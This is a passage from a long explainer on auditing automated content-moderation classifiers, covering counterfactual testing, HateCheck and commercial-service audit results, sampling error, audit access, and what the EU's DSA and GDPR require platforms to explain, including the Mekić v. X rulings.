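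*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. Shortcuts may also be easier to spot in text than in images, since a reader can recognise an odd word at once. For example, the word "Posting", which came from message headers, stood out when LIME highlighted it in the classifier of posts about religion. But a highlight on "you" would be much less likely to raise suspicion, even if the model wrongly treated the word as a sign of toxicity.

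### People whose posts were removed

Research on users has mostly measured whether they think a decision is fair. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites a survey of 907 Reddit users whose posts had been removed. Of these, 18% considered the removal appropriate, and 37% did not understand why it had happened. Users who had received an explanation, or who knew the community's rules, were more likely to think the decision fair. The paper also cites a study which found that explanations from both people and bots influenced users' later behaviour. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) cautions that users who continue posting after an explanation may be following the rule or may have learned how to get around it.

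A plausible but false reason could also make a removal seem fair, so these results do not show that explanations help users recognise mistakes. Users do have an advantage over moderators because they know what they meant. If the platform tells the woman in the example that it removed her post because of the slur, she can reply that she was quoting her manager. Highlighting the slur might mislead a hurried moderator, but it would show the user what to address in an appeal, which a link to the general rules would not.

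## What an audit can establish by testing behaviour

When the woman who quoted her manager's slur appeals, a reviewer who can run the classifier does not need an explanation method to start investigating. The reviewer can edit the post, score it again and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the whole post was: "My manager called me a ___ in front of everyone. I'm the only Muslim on the team, and I'm not staying quiet about it." The platform removes posts that score above 0.5. These scores are invented:

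| Version | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | Removed |
| "Christian" in place of "Muslim" | 0.92 | Removed |
| "liar" in place of the slur | 0.06 | Stays up |
| "Nobody should use that word" added at the end | 0.93 | Removed |
| "You're a ___" in place of the whole post | 0.95 | Removed, correctly |

Replacing the slur with "liar" keeps the post up. Because the classifier always gives the same text the same score, this proves that the choice between these two words decides the outcome for this post. Testing "genius" as well would rule out an odd effect specific to "liar". The proof needs no baseline or linear approximation, which is why "Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution", which proves limits on importance scores, recommends querying the model directly.

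The edit does not prove that the slur alone was enough, since "called me a" may have contributed. The result applies to one post and one trained copy of the model, and a copy trained with another random seed might have given a different result. The edit also does not prove that the removal was a mistake, because a policy could treat a manager who says "liar" differently from one who uses a slur. The removal is wrong because the policy lets people quote slurs used against them, and a person has to judge whether a post does that.

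An auditor can establish more by swapping the group name. Few policies would treat this post differently if its author were Christian, so a changed decision would be evidence of unequal treatment even if people disagreed about whether the post broke a rule. In this example, the swap makes almost no difference.

An unchanged decision is weaker evidence. If the reviewer sees only decisions, a drop in score from 0.94 to 0.55 looks like no effect. The added text may also never have reached the model. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service, scored only the first 501 characters of a text and that its documentation did not mention this. An auditor who added a condemning sentence to the end of a long post would have seen no change and might have concluded that the model ignored condemnation. Moving the sentence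 to the start would have exposed the mistake.

The reviewer also has to think of the right edit. Arab News' *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* reports that Facebook once apologised because its algorithms had confused the Al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem with a militant group called the Al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade. Replacing the mosque's name with another mosque's would have revealed the confusion, but a reviewer would have had to suspect the name already to try that edit.

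### HateCheck

A functional test does the same thing systematically, with many short texts that all check one ability. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote such tests for hate speech classifiers. They interviewed 21 people from 16 organisations that deal with online hate. One complained that systems flag posts that quote abuse to condemn it. The finished set has 29 tests and 3,728 texts. Eighteen tests contain different forms of hate, and eleven contain harmless texts that resemble it.

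Five people labelled every text in HateCheck, and their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Röttger and colleagues had left out contested material, such as jokes, from the start. After the labelling, they also discarded the few texts on which two or more labellers disagreed with the intended label, and others built from the same templates. An error on HateCheck is therefore much harder to blame on the label than an error on Civil Comments.

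The researchers fine-tuned BERT on two different collections of tweets and also tested Perspective's score for attacks on identity. The table gives the percentage of texts that each model classified correctly:

| Test | Correct answer | BERT, first collection | BERT, second collection | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate expressed with a slur | Hateful | 60.4 | 41.0 | 66.0 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | Harmless | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
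| Quoting hate to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |
| Condemning hate without quoting it | Harmless | 29.1 | 29.8 | 18.4 |
| Negated hate ("No … deserves to die") | Harmless | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Neutral mention of a group | Harmless | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 |
| Harmless swearing | Harmless | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |

Both BERT models flagged roughly 70% of the texts that condemned hate. One model handled neutral mentions of groups far better than the other, but an audit based only on F1 would have missed this difference because their scores on ordinary held-out tweets were almost the same, 70.8 and 70.3. The models had the same architecture, so the difference probably comes from the training data.

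Even a single test score can average over very different behaviour. The first BERT model classified 39.5% of the texts with reclaimed slurs correctly, but its accuracy was 100% for one slur, 89.5% for another and zero for the remaining three. A score on harmless texts also means little without the score on their hateful counterparts. SiftNinja, a commercial service, correctly classified 96.2% of the harmless texts that negate hateful statements, but only because it flagged very little of anything, including just 9% of the hateful texts.

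HateCheck does not measure a model's error rate on real traffic. A model that flags 73% of the test sentences that quote hate to condemn it may flag a different share of such posts on a platform, because users' posts are longer and messier than sentences written by researchers. The overall score also depends on the mix of tests. The first BERT model classified 63.2% of all the texts correctly, and about two thirds of the texts were hateful. If two thirds had been harmless, it would have scored about 48% with the same accuracy on each kind of text.

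Röttger and colleagues point out that passing a test shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness. Some of the newest models pass most of HateCheck's tests, including the two that scored above 0.95 in the study of split decisions. But HateCheck has been public since 2020, and developers may have trained on it. When Melis and colleagues used it on three language models, they could rule this out for only one. An auditor is better off writing new sentences to test the same abilities and keeping them private.

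Other languages need their own tests. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages, with 27 tests for most of them. It leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalent, so a model that passes every test may still mishandle them. Translating a word can also be a useful test. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites a study in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

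### Audits of commercial services

*Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues' audit of five commercial services, combined ordinary test sets with tests that swap one group's name for another's. The table shows how often each service made each kind of error in 2024. Half of the texts in each test set were hateful or toxic. The hate in ToxiGen, one of the test sets, is mostly implicit.

| Service | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful texts missed | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: toxic texts missed |
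|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 58.4% | 1.8% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

One of these figures is doubtful. The paper gives OpenAI's accuracy on ToxiGen as 70.3%, which would mean that the service missed about 54% of the hateful texts, not 33.2%.

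Perspective did well on Civil Comments, a dataset published by Jigsaw, but missed three quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen. Jigsaw's documentation reported that Perspective would score a toxic text higher than a harmless one 97% to 99% of the time. The audit found that it did so 97% of the time on Civil Comments and between 70% and 83% of the time on the other three datasets. A company's test results can therefore be accurate but reveal little about how its classifier handles texts unlike its test data.

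For the swaps, Hartmann and colleagues put 34 neutral terms for marginalised groups into sentences and compared each with a counterpart from a dominant group. They scored 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs derived from HateXplain, and calculated for each pair

$$\text{gap}=f(x_{\text{dominant}})-f(x_{\text{marginalised}})$$

A negative gap means the marginalised group's name raised the score. For "gay" the average gap was −0.24, enough to take a sentence from 0.40 to 0.64. Terms for Latino people mostly scored slightly lower than "white". The gaps were larger in harmless sentences, because a hateful sentence already scores near the maximum, so a name can add little.

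The swaps also helped to test what caused other errors. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. It also did badly on statements about Muslims. Error rates alone could not show whether the names of the groups caused these errors. Inserting terms for Muslims hardly raised Google's scores, which casts doubt on that explanation for the errors about Muslims. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that related words, such as "Islam", caused them instead.

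### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access to Perspective in February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Existing users can run queries until the service closes at the end of December.

This matters for outside audits because Perspective was free, fast and unusually well documented. *Bye Bye Perspective API* found 241 papers that used or studied it. In 83 of them, researchers tested Perspective or compared other models with it. In 140, they used its scores as a tool, for example to track abuse on a platform or to filter training data for language models. Most platforms have never let outsiders query their classifiers. The paper adds that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much, and that its closed competitors may be no better.

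A released archive preserves Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use it to check old findings and to compare new classifiers with Perspective, but not to test new edits. For example, someone who wants to know in January whether Perspective would have passed a certain sentence with "Muslim" changed to "Christian" can find out only if the archive contains both versions.

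Results were hard to repeat even while the service ran, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for testing language models, about 10,000 texts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of toxic texts fell by 49%. A toxicity ranking of 37 language models also changed, although their answers had not.

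The obvious replacements have similar weaknesses. OpenAI's moderation service is also free, but the model name that users call always points to the latest version, so the model can change between audits. Anyone can download Detoxify and keep a copy, which solves this problem, but its training data and definition of toxicity both come from Jigsaw.

### How many posts to check

To learn how often a classifier errs in real use, an auditor needs a random sample of real posts and people to judge them. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random posts is $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 4.9% when $p$ is 1%. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 posts can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. With no errors in $n$ posts, the limit is about $3/n$, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 posts.

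When errors do turn up, the usual margin for 95% confidence is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the error rate in the sample. For the 118 wrong flags out of 314 in the test by Dhara and Sheth, this gives 38%, plus or minus 5 percentage points. Halving the margin would take four times as many flags. The margin covers only the luck of the draw, so it does not allow for wrong labels or for a platform whose users write differently.

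A random sample of removed posts gives a better estimate of how many removals were wrong than appeals do. People whose posts broke the rules are probably less likely to appeal, and many people with a good case never appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed could be far above or below the share of removals that were wrong.

A sample of flagged posts also cannot reveal missed violations, because those are among the posts the classifier passed. In the invented example at the start, the classifier passed 9,800 of the day's 10,000 posts, and 20 of those 9,800 broke the rules. A random sample of 300 passed posts would contain no violations 54% of the time. An auditor who found none could conclude only that fewer than about 1% of the passed posts, or 98, were violations. Because the classifier caught 80 violations, its recall could be anywhere from 45% to 100%.

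The people who judge the sample also make errors. If they mistake 1% of acceptable posts for violations, they will wrongly report about three missed violations in every 300 posts, five times the expected number of real ones.

An auditor who can see the scores can do better by checking more posts where violations are likely. The estimated number of missed violations is then

$$\hat m=\sum_h N_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

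for score ranges $h$ that contain $N_h$ passed posts, of which the auditor checks $n_h$ and finds $k_h$ violations. Suppose 50,000 posts fell just short of the threshold and 930,000 scored much lower. The auditor checks 1,000 of each and finds 25 violations in the first group and one in the second, so the estimate is 1,250 + 930 = 2,180. The first number is fairly reliable. The second rests on one post, and the true figure could be anything from about 24 to 5,200. Violations that the classifier confidently passes are the hardest to count.

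### Percentages without a denominator

Companies often publish a figure that can be mistaken for recall. Facebook reported that in one quarter it acted on 1.9 million pieces of terrorist propaganda and had found 99.5% of them before users reported them. The Regional Cooperation Council's *The Problem With Using AI To Fight Terrorism On Social Media* points out that the *New York Times* misreported this as Facebook's software finding 99.5% of the terrorist content on the site. If both the software and users had missed another 1.9 million pieces, the published figure would have been the same, but the software would have found only about half of the terrorist content.

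A leaked figure about the same company is also hard to interpret. Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, released internal documents that became public in 2021. Citing them, MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) reports that moderators "flag inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77 percent of the time". *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, attributes the wrongly removed Arabic content to the company's algorithms. The documents also include complaints about filters that produce many false positives, so both people and software made such mistakes. But if moderators made the decisions behind the 77 percent figure, it cannot measure a classifier's error rate.

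It is also unclear what the 77% is a share of. It may be the share of terrorism removals that were wrong. It cannot be the share of all harmless Arabic posts that were removed, since Facebook plainly did not remove three quarters of them. On the first reading, if Facebook had removed 1,000 of every million Arabic posts as terrorist content, 770 of those removals would have been mistakes. Precision would be terrible, although the mistakes would affect fewer than one post in a thousand. To find out, an auditor would need a random sample of removals, with a record of whether software or a person made each decision.

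An average error rate can also hide poor performance in some languages. Meta recently said that in its latest tests, its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes this statement alongside complaints from Meta's staff that the systems remove posts wrongly and struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Both the statement and the complaints could be true. Suppose people get 9% of decisions wrong in every language, and 90% of decisions concern English posts. If the new systems get 7% wrong in English and 15% wrong in other languages, they still make about 13% fewer mistakes overall. An audit therefore needs a separate sample for each language.

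### What weights and training data add

How much access auditors need is a matter of dispute. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish black-box access, which allows only queries, from white-box access to a model's weights and internal calculations. They use the term outside-the-box access for information about how a company built and uses the system. Applied to the post with the quoted slur, each kind of access answers different questions:

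| Access | What an auditor can do | What it can reveal about the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Score edited posts and test sets | Whether the slur changed the decision |
| Weights | Trace the computation, search for failures with gradients, keep a fixed copy | Which parts of the network carried the effect of the slur |
| Training data and labelling guide | Count and reread the relevant posts, check what annotators had to do | Whether the data lacked harmless quotations or labelled them as abuse |
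| Thresholds, filters and review records | Examine each step separately | Whether the classifier or something else removed the post |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries can mislead auditors. There are far too many possible texts to test them all, so the results depend on which ones the auditor chooses. A system may pass a simple test for discrimination and still have biases that the test does not detect, and a company that knows the test can improve its results without fixing the underlying fault. Queries also do not show whether a result comes from the model or from the filters around it, as with Perspective's 501-character limit.

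Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that query access is the minimum every auditor should have, and often most of what an auditor needs. Their best argument is that a query result definitely describes the system. If the training data contain "gay" mostly in insults, the model may or may not have learned a shortcut from this, and an auditor can find out only by running it. Queries also don't expose trade secrets, and the same test works on any model, even after the company replaces it. Cen and Alur accept that auditors can't learn about a developer's intentions or working practices from queries, and that some audits need more.

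Most of Casper and colleagues' examples for white-box access concern language models that may have hidden, dangerous abilities. For a moderation classifier, the main benefit of having the weights may simply be that the auditor can keep a copy that nobody can retrain or switch off, and query it without limit. The weights also let the auditor trace the computation, but this has so far explained few individual errors.

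The labelling guide may explain more. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is both rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Jigsaw's annotators could apply the label when a comment met only one of these two conditions. Someone with query access could have found that Perspective flagged rude remarks that would drive nobody away, but not that the instructions allowed annotators to label such remarks toxic. Jigsaw also did not document who its annotators were. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues call Perspective's bias against African American English measurable but not explicable, because outsiders cannot tell whether it came from the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts. They have asked Jigsaw to release the annotation guidelines and model versions before it closes the service.

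Cen and Alur also propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the company complies, and rejects it only if the data would be very unlikely if it were true. This makes the burden of proof explicit. Suppose a rule says that no more than a third of flags may be wrong, and an audit finds that 118 of 314 flags are wrong. If the true share were exactly a third, a result at least this bad would occur about 6% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so a company presumed to comply would pass. If the company had to prove compliance, it would fail, because 38% of the flags checked were wrong. Since the same data can lead to either verdict, someone has to choose the presumption before the audit begins.

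### Does an audit need explanations at all?

There is a good case that an audit doesn't need to explain a model's errors. Wrong decisions harm users, and an auditor can measure them, and differences between groups, without knowing how the model works. If an explanation attributes a decision to a slur in a post, the auditor still has to edit the slur and check whether the decision changes. The explanation was misleading if the test doesn't confirm it, and even if the test does, the evidence comes from the test. An auditor with a limited budget could therefore spend all of it on tests.

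But tests reveal only failures that someone thought to look for or that are common enough to turn up in a sample. Suppose a classifier has an unknown fault that affects one message in 10,000. A random sample of 300 messages has a 3% chance of including an affected message, and it would take about 30,000 messages to raise the chance to 95%. On a service like Roblox, with 6.1 billion chat messages a day, the same fault would affect 610,000 messages daily. HateCheck would not catch the fault unless one of its 29 tests covered it.

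Explanations can help here by suggesting what to test. LIME highlighted the word "Posting" in the classifier of posts about religion, and the explanation of one error led Nozza to the hashtags in a set of tweets about immigrants. In both cases the researchers then confirmed the suspicion in other ways, so the explanation did not have to be exactly right. There is little evidence that this works reliably, and people who saw explanations of faulty image classifiers mostly failed to notice shortcuts they had not heard of. Still, a method that suggests ten wrong tests and one right one could be worthwhile, because an auditor can check each suspicion by editing the text and running only a few queries.

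An auditor should generate these explanations independently, because a company can supply misleading ones. Generating them takes access and time. In the audit of commercial services, applying SHAP to the errors on two datasets required more than a million queries. Perspective allowed one query per second, so its part of the analysis took two weeks of continuous requests.

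## What the law requires platforms to explain

An audit can show how often a classifier is wrong, but a user whose post was removed wants to know the reason for that decision. Two European Union laws give users some right to an explanation. The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online platforms and has applied in full since February 2024. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. *The Digital Services Act*, a European Commission guide for the public, says that if users lose content, "platforms must explain why this has been done".

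"Why" is ambiguous here. Suppose a platform removes the post in which a woman quotes the slur her manager used against her. The platform could tell her any of these things:

- **The rule:** the post breaks the ban on slurs in the hate speech policy.
- **The automation:** software found and removed the post, and nobody read it first.
- **The model's reason:** with "liar" in place of the slur, the score would have been 0.06 instead of 0.94, and the post would have stayed up.

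The DSA clearly entitles users to know which rule a platform applied and whether it used automation, and the platform can find both in its own records. To explain why the classifier produced its result, the platform has to investigate the classifier. Any right to that explanation comes mainly from the GDPR and is much less certain.

### What each article of the DSA covers

The table summarises the relevant duties, drawn mostly from the text the Council of the EU published when the law was adopted. "Very large" platforms have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

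| Article | What the platform must do | Who benefits | What it explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Report on its moderation every year, with indicators of accuracy and possible error rates for automated tools | The public | The automation, in total |
| 17 | Send a statement of reasons for each restriction | The affected user | The rule and the automation |
| 20 | Decide complaints with reasons, and not by automation alone | The user who complains | The rule |
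| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit, if very large | Regulators and the public | Whether the platform met its duties |
| 40 | Give access to data and explain its algorithms, if very large | Regulators, and approved researchers for data | How the model works in general |
| 69 and 72 | Give access to algorithms and databases and explain them, if very large | The Commission | Potentially the model's reason |

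Article 15 requires error indicators but does not define an error rate. In the invented example at the start, a classifier wrongly flagged 120 of 9,900 acceptable posts and missed 20 of 100 violations. Its error rate could be reported as 1.4% of all decisions, 1.2% of acceptable posts, 20% of violations or 60% of flags. If the platform counted only removals that it later reversed, and 30 of the 120 wrongly flagged users complained successfully, the rate would be 15% of removals. Readers can't compare two platforms without knowing which rate each one used. Article 42 also requires very large platforms to break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language, so a good average in English shouldn't hide poor accuracy in Maltese.

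Article 17 matters most to the woman in the example. The platform must tell her which restriction it imposed, the "facts and circumstances relied on", whether it used automation to find the post or to decide what to do about it, and how she can appeal. If the platform relied on its own terms, it must name the term and explain why it considers the post incompatible with that term. It must give her all this information by the time the restriction takes effect.

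These words arguably cover the model's reason. If a classifier removed the post because of the slur, then the slur is a fact the platform relied on. The statement must also be as precise and specific as "reasonably possible", and specific enough for the user to appeal effectively. Replacing one word and scoring the post again takes a fraction of a second, so a platform could hardly call this check unreasonable for a post under appeal.

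The more natural reading, though, is that the article requires only a justification, because the platform must say why it *considers* the post incompatible with a rule. "The post contains a slur, and rule 4 bans slurs" would probably be enough, even if the classifier had reacted to the word "Muslim". A platform could also have a language model write a fluent justification for each removal, which might have nothing to do with how the classifier reached its score.

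Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain, free of charge. The platform must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", which is weaker than requiring a person to read every complaint. If the user still disagrees, a certified outside body can review the dispute under Article 21, normally within 90 days. Its decision isn't binding, but the platform pays the fees if the user wins.

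Article 37 gives auditors access to "all relevant data and premises" and lets them ask questions. But they audit compliance with the DSA's duties, so under Article 17 they would most obviously check whether the platform sent its statements and included the required items. Article 14 could take an audit further because it requires platforms to enforce their rules objectively and with regard for users' fundamental rights. A classifier that removes more harmless posts about Muslims than about Christians could breach that requirement, and an auditor could check for this by swapping group names in posts. No article requires the auditor to establish why the model made a particular mistake.

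Platforms must give regulators the most detailed explanations. Article 40, as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*, requires very large platforms to explain on request "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of their algorithmic systems. The Commission can also demand explanations of algorithms during inspections under Article 69 and when it monitors compliance under Article 72. The Commission could use these powers to ask why a classifier flags people who quote slurs, but the woman can't use them herself.

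### When a removal counts as an automated decision

The GDPR is older than the DSA and doesn't mention moderation. Article 22 prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless a contract makes the decision necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed to it. A person subject to a decision covered by Article 22 can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" under Article 15.

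Whether a removed post meets this description is unclear. In its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025), the European Data Protection Board accepts that some removals could affect a user significantly, but it gives no threshold. Losing an account with years of contacts probably qualifies, while losing one comment about a manager may not.

The draft is stricter about human involvement. A removal still counts as solely automated if the person involved has no real influence or "draws strongly" on the software's recommendation. A moderator who approves nearly every flag in a few seconds may therefore make no legal difference. A platform could show that its moderators have influence by publishing how often they overrule the classifier and how often those decisions are correct.

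Companies objected to the draft's application of Article 22 to the automated removal of illegal content. The EDPB (2026) noted these objections in a report on its consultation, which drew 33 responses, 18 of them from businesses and business associations. The draft had also warned that even a low error rate produces many errors on a very large platform, and EDRi (2025), a network of digital rights groups, welcomed this attention to error rates.

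The final guidelines, which the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted on 17 September 2026, give platforms more room to automate moderation decisions. According to the EDPB's summary of the change, moderation is of substantial public interest, and the DSA provides the safeguards required by the GDPR's exception for automated decisions authorised by law. The GDPR bars automated decisions based on specially protected data, such as sexual orientation and religion, unless the person has explicitly consented or a substantial public interest justifies them. The reference to public interest therefore matters for comments such as "I'm gay and sick of these trolls", which mention the writer's sexual orientation.

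The change appears in the part of the guidelines about users' reports of illegal content. It is less clear how far it applies when a platform uses classifiers to search for violations of its own rules, as most of those in the earlier sections do.

Article 22 of the GDPR expressly guarantees human review of automated decisions based on a contract or consent, but when a law authorises the decision, it leaves the safeguards to that law. A user whose content is removed under this exception would have to rely on the DSA's complaint procedure for a human review. The user would still have a right to information about the logic behind the decision, because Article 15 makes no exception for decisions authorised by law.

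The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025, may bring further changes. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of permitted automated decisions and clarify that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. It would also let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than protecting the requester's data. It would not amend the DSA. Ten months later, the board's final guidelines still relied on the existing exception in Article 22.

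### What a meaningful explanation is

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her credit insufficient. She asked the credit agency how the assessment worked but did not get a satisfactory answer.

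The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not understand either. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the explanation contains trade secrets, it has to show the material to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the interests on each side.

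This is close to the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations. A convincing story that did not match the procedure actually applied would fail the court's test. BERT's 110 million weights would also fail, although they describe the model completely. A counterfactual edit fits the test much better. For example, "With 'liar' in place of the slur, your post would have stayed up" is short, true and easy to understand, and the platform can find it with one query.

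However, the case concerned credit scoring, where a few facts such as income usually matter and each has a clear alternative. A post can be edited in countless ways, and the platform would choose which edit to report. It could choose one that is true but unhelpful, such as saying that the post would have stayed up if the woman had written about a different subject. A regulator applying the ruling to moderation would need to require the smallest change that reverses the decision, or a fixed set of changes that always includes swapping group names. The ruling also doesn't help a user whose removal is too minor to count as a significant decision.

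### Danny Mekić against X

The best-documented dispute about an unexplained automated restriction began on 11 October 2023, when Danny Mekić, a Dutch PhD candidate with more than 20,000 followers, posted on X about an EU proposal to scan private messages for images of child abuse. The post quoted a critic of the plan and linked to a news story whose headline contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's automatic detection system flagged the post, and X restricted his whole account.

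X did not tell Danny Mekić that it had restricted him. Leiden University's *Danny Mekić and X back in court* (2025) reports that he heard from other users that they could no longer find him. According to Leerssen's *The DSA's first shadow banning case* (2024), Mekić sent several emails, and after a month X answered with a general statement about its automated systems for detecting child exploitation, without saying whether it had restricted him. In January 2024, after he had gone to court, a letter on X's behalf confirmed that one of his posts had triggered the restriction. X had reviewed the post, found that it broke no rule and lifted the restriction.

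Mekić sued under the European small claims procedure and represented himself. On 5 July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had violated two articles of the DSA (Golunova, 2024, *District Court of Amsterdam rules that X has violated the DSA*). X had no proper contact point for users and had hidden his account from search suggestions without a statement of reasons. The court awarded Mekić $1.87, the share of his subscription fee that covered the period of the restriction.

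X had argued that hiding an account from search suggestions was not a restriction it had to explain, and that explaining every such measure would be disproportionate. The court rejected both arguments. Article 17 explicitly covers restrictions on visibility and contains no general exception for measures that are burdensome to explain.

But the court refused to order a new statement of reasons, because X had explained itself during the proceedings and reversed the restriction. In its letter, X had named the post and admitted the mistake but, according to the court's summary, had not mentioned what in the post triggered the system. The trigger was probably the word in the headline, and X could have checked by replacing that word and running the system again. If the system was a simple list of words rather than a classifier, as it may have been, X could have named the trigger without any test.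 The case therefore established that users must be told of a restriction and the grounds for it, but left open whether they are entitled to learn why a model flagged their post.

Mekić had more success under the GDPR. In a separate case, he demanded the data X held about him, and the same court ordered X to provide more, including internal moderation records called Guano Notes. X handed over the notes with large parts blacked out, citing trade secrets, and appealed. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read the complete notes and went through X's objections section by section.

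X lost on most of its arguments for withholding information. It could not explain how showing Mekić the labels for unsuitable content on his own account would help anyone get around its systems. The spam labels were few and partly outdated. The labels from the advertising system showed only a level of reliability, not the logic behind it. X was allowed to withhold the names of employees. It could also withhold the exact times of automated actions, because bot operators could use them to work out how fast its defences react, and knowing the day was enough for Mekić.

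The court's reasoning about the advertising labels limits how much the ruling can help other users. The court saw no danger in releasing the labels because they did not reveal how the system worked. A user who receives a copy learns what the software recorded about the account, which is more than X had volunteered, but not why the software recorded it.

The appeal ruling of 14 April 2026 took effect immediately. Answering questions from parliament, the Dutch state secretary for justice said that the ruling applied the existing right of access and was not a new interpretation, and that companies can successfully refuse access only in exceptional circumstances (van Bruggen, 2026, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*).

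Tom Vandendriessche, a Belgian member of the European Parliament, won much more money on similar facts. Leerssen reports that a court in Ghent awarded him €27,279 because Meta had wrongly restricted his visibility without telling him. The court relied on the GDPR because the events predated the DSA. According to BDK Advokati's *Recent judicial scrutiny of the shadow banning practices*, the court found that Meta had not told him that an automated decision existed, what logic it followed or what consequences it would have. The court stressed that its judgment did not automatically apply to other restrictions.

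Both men noticed that something was wrong. Leerssen, who later co-wrote an expert opinion on Mekić's access case, notes that users can test whether an account appears in search but can hardly prove that a platform shows its posts to fewer people. In such cases, the user cannot appeal until the platform sends the statement that Article 17 requires. Leerssen sees a serious lack of compliance with that article across the major platforms.

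### Reports and audits in 2026

The documents published under the DSA should show whether this has improved. Very large platforms publish risk assessments and audit reports every year, and most of the 2026 documents appeared in recent weeks. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) introduces a searchable library of these documents and compares the filings of 12 services.

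The topics they traced through all 12 are the Commission's guidelines on protecting minors, age checks, generative AI, and scams. The accuracy of automated moderation is not among them. The clearest audit result they report is that the auditor FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, after rejecting the company's reasons for not verifying ages across its site. This shows that an auditor can disagree with a platform on substance, not just check that documents exist. But the disagreement was about a missing safeguard, which is easier to establish than a classifier's error rate.

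TikTok's risk assessment reports that the platform labelled 75.7 million videos as AI-generated between April 2025 and March 2026, about 70% of them automatically. The total alone doesn't show how many of those roughly 53 million automated labels were wrong. An error rate of 1% would mean about 530,000 mislabelled videos, and a rate of 10% would mean 5.3 million. Scott and Jahangir also note that it was unclear whether the labelled videos were all the synthetic videos on the platform, so it is also unknown how many TikTok missed.

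Meta's published precision for Facebook, about 91%, is more informative, but it doesn't show how well the company's classifiers perform in each language.

The documents measure each company against the risks that the DSA lists. Scott and Jahangir caution that the documents do not establish whether platforms keep users safe. A platform could therefore receive a positive audit opinion on Article 15 for publishing the error rate of its automated tools, even if that rate was high.

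The European Commission is still working on getting comparable data from platforms, which report through two systems. One is the twice-yearly transparency reports, which have had a standard format since July 2025, and the other is a public database that collects platforms' statements of reasons almost in real time. On 2 December 2026 the Commission met with national regulators and with very large platforms and search engines. Its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* lists what they discussed: the format of the transparency reports, the labels for categories of violations, the quality of the data, and inconsistencies in how platforms apply the two systems.

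These are basic problems to have almost three years after the DSA took full effect. The category labels record which rule a platform applied, so if one platform files a slur under hate speech and another files it under harassment, even the simplest of the three explanations can't be compared across platforms. The database also doesn't contain the removed posts, so researchers can use it to count automated removals but not to check whether those removals were correct.

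### Is the rule enough?

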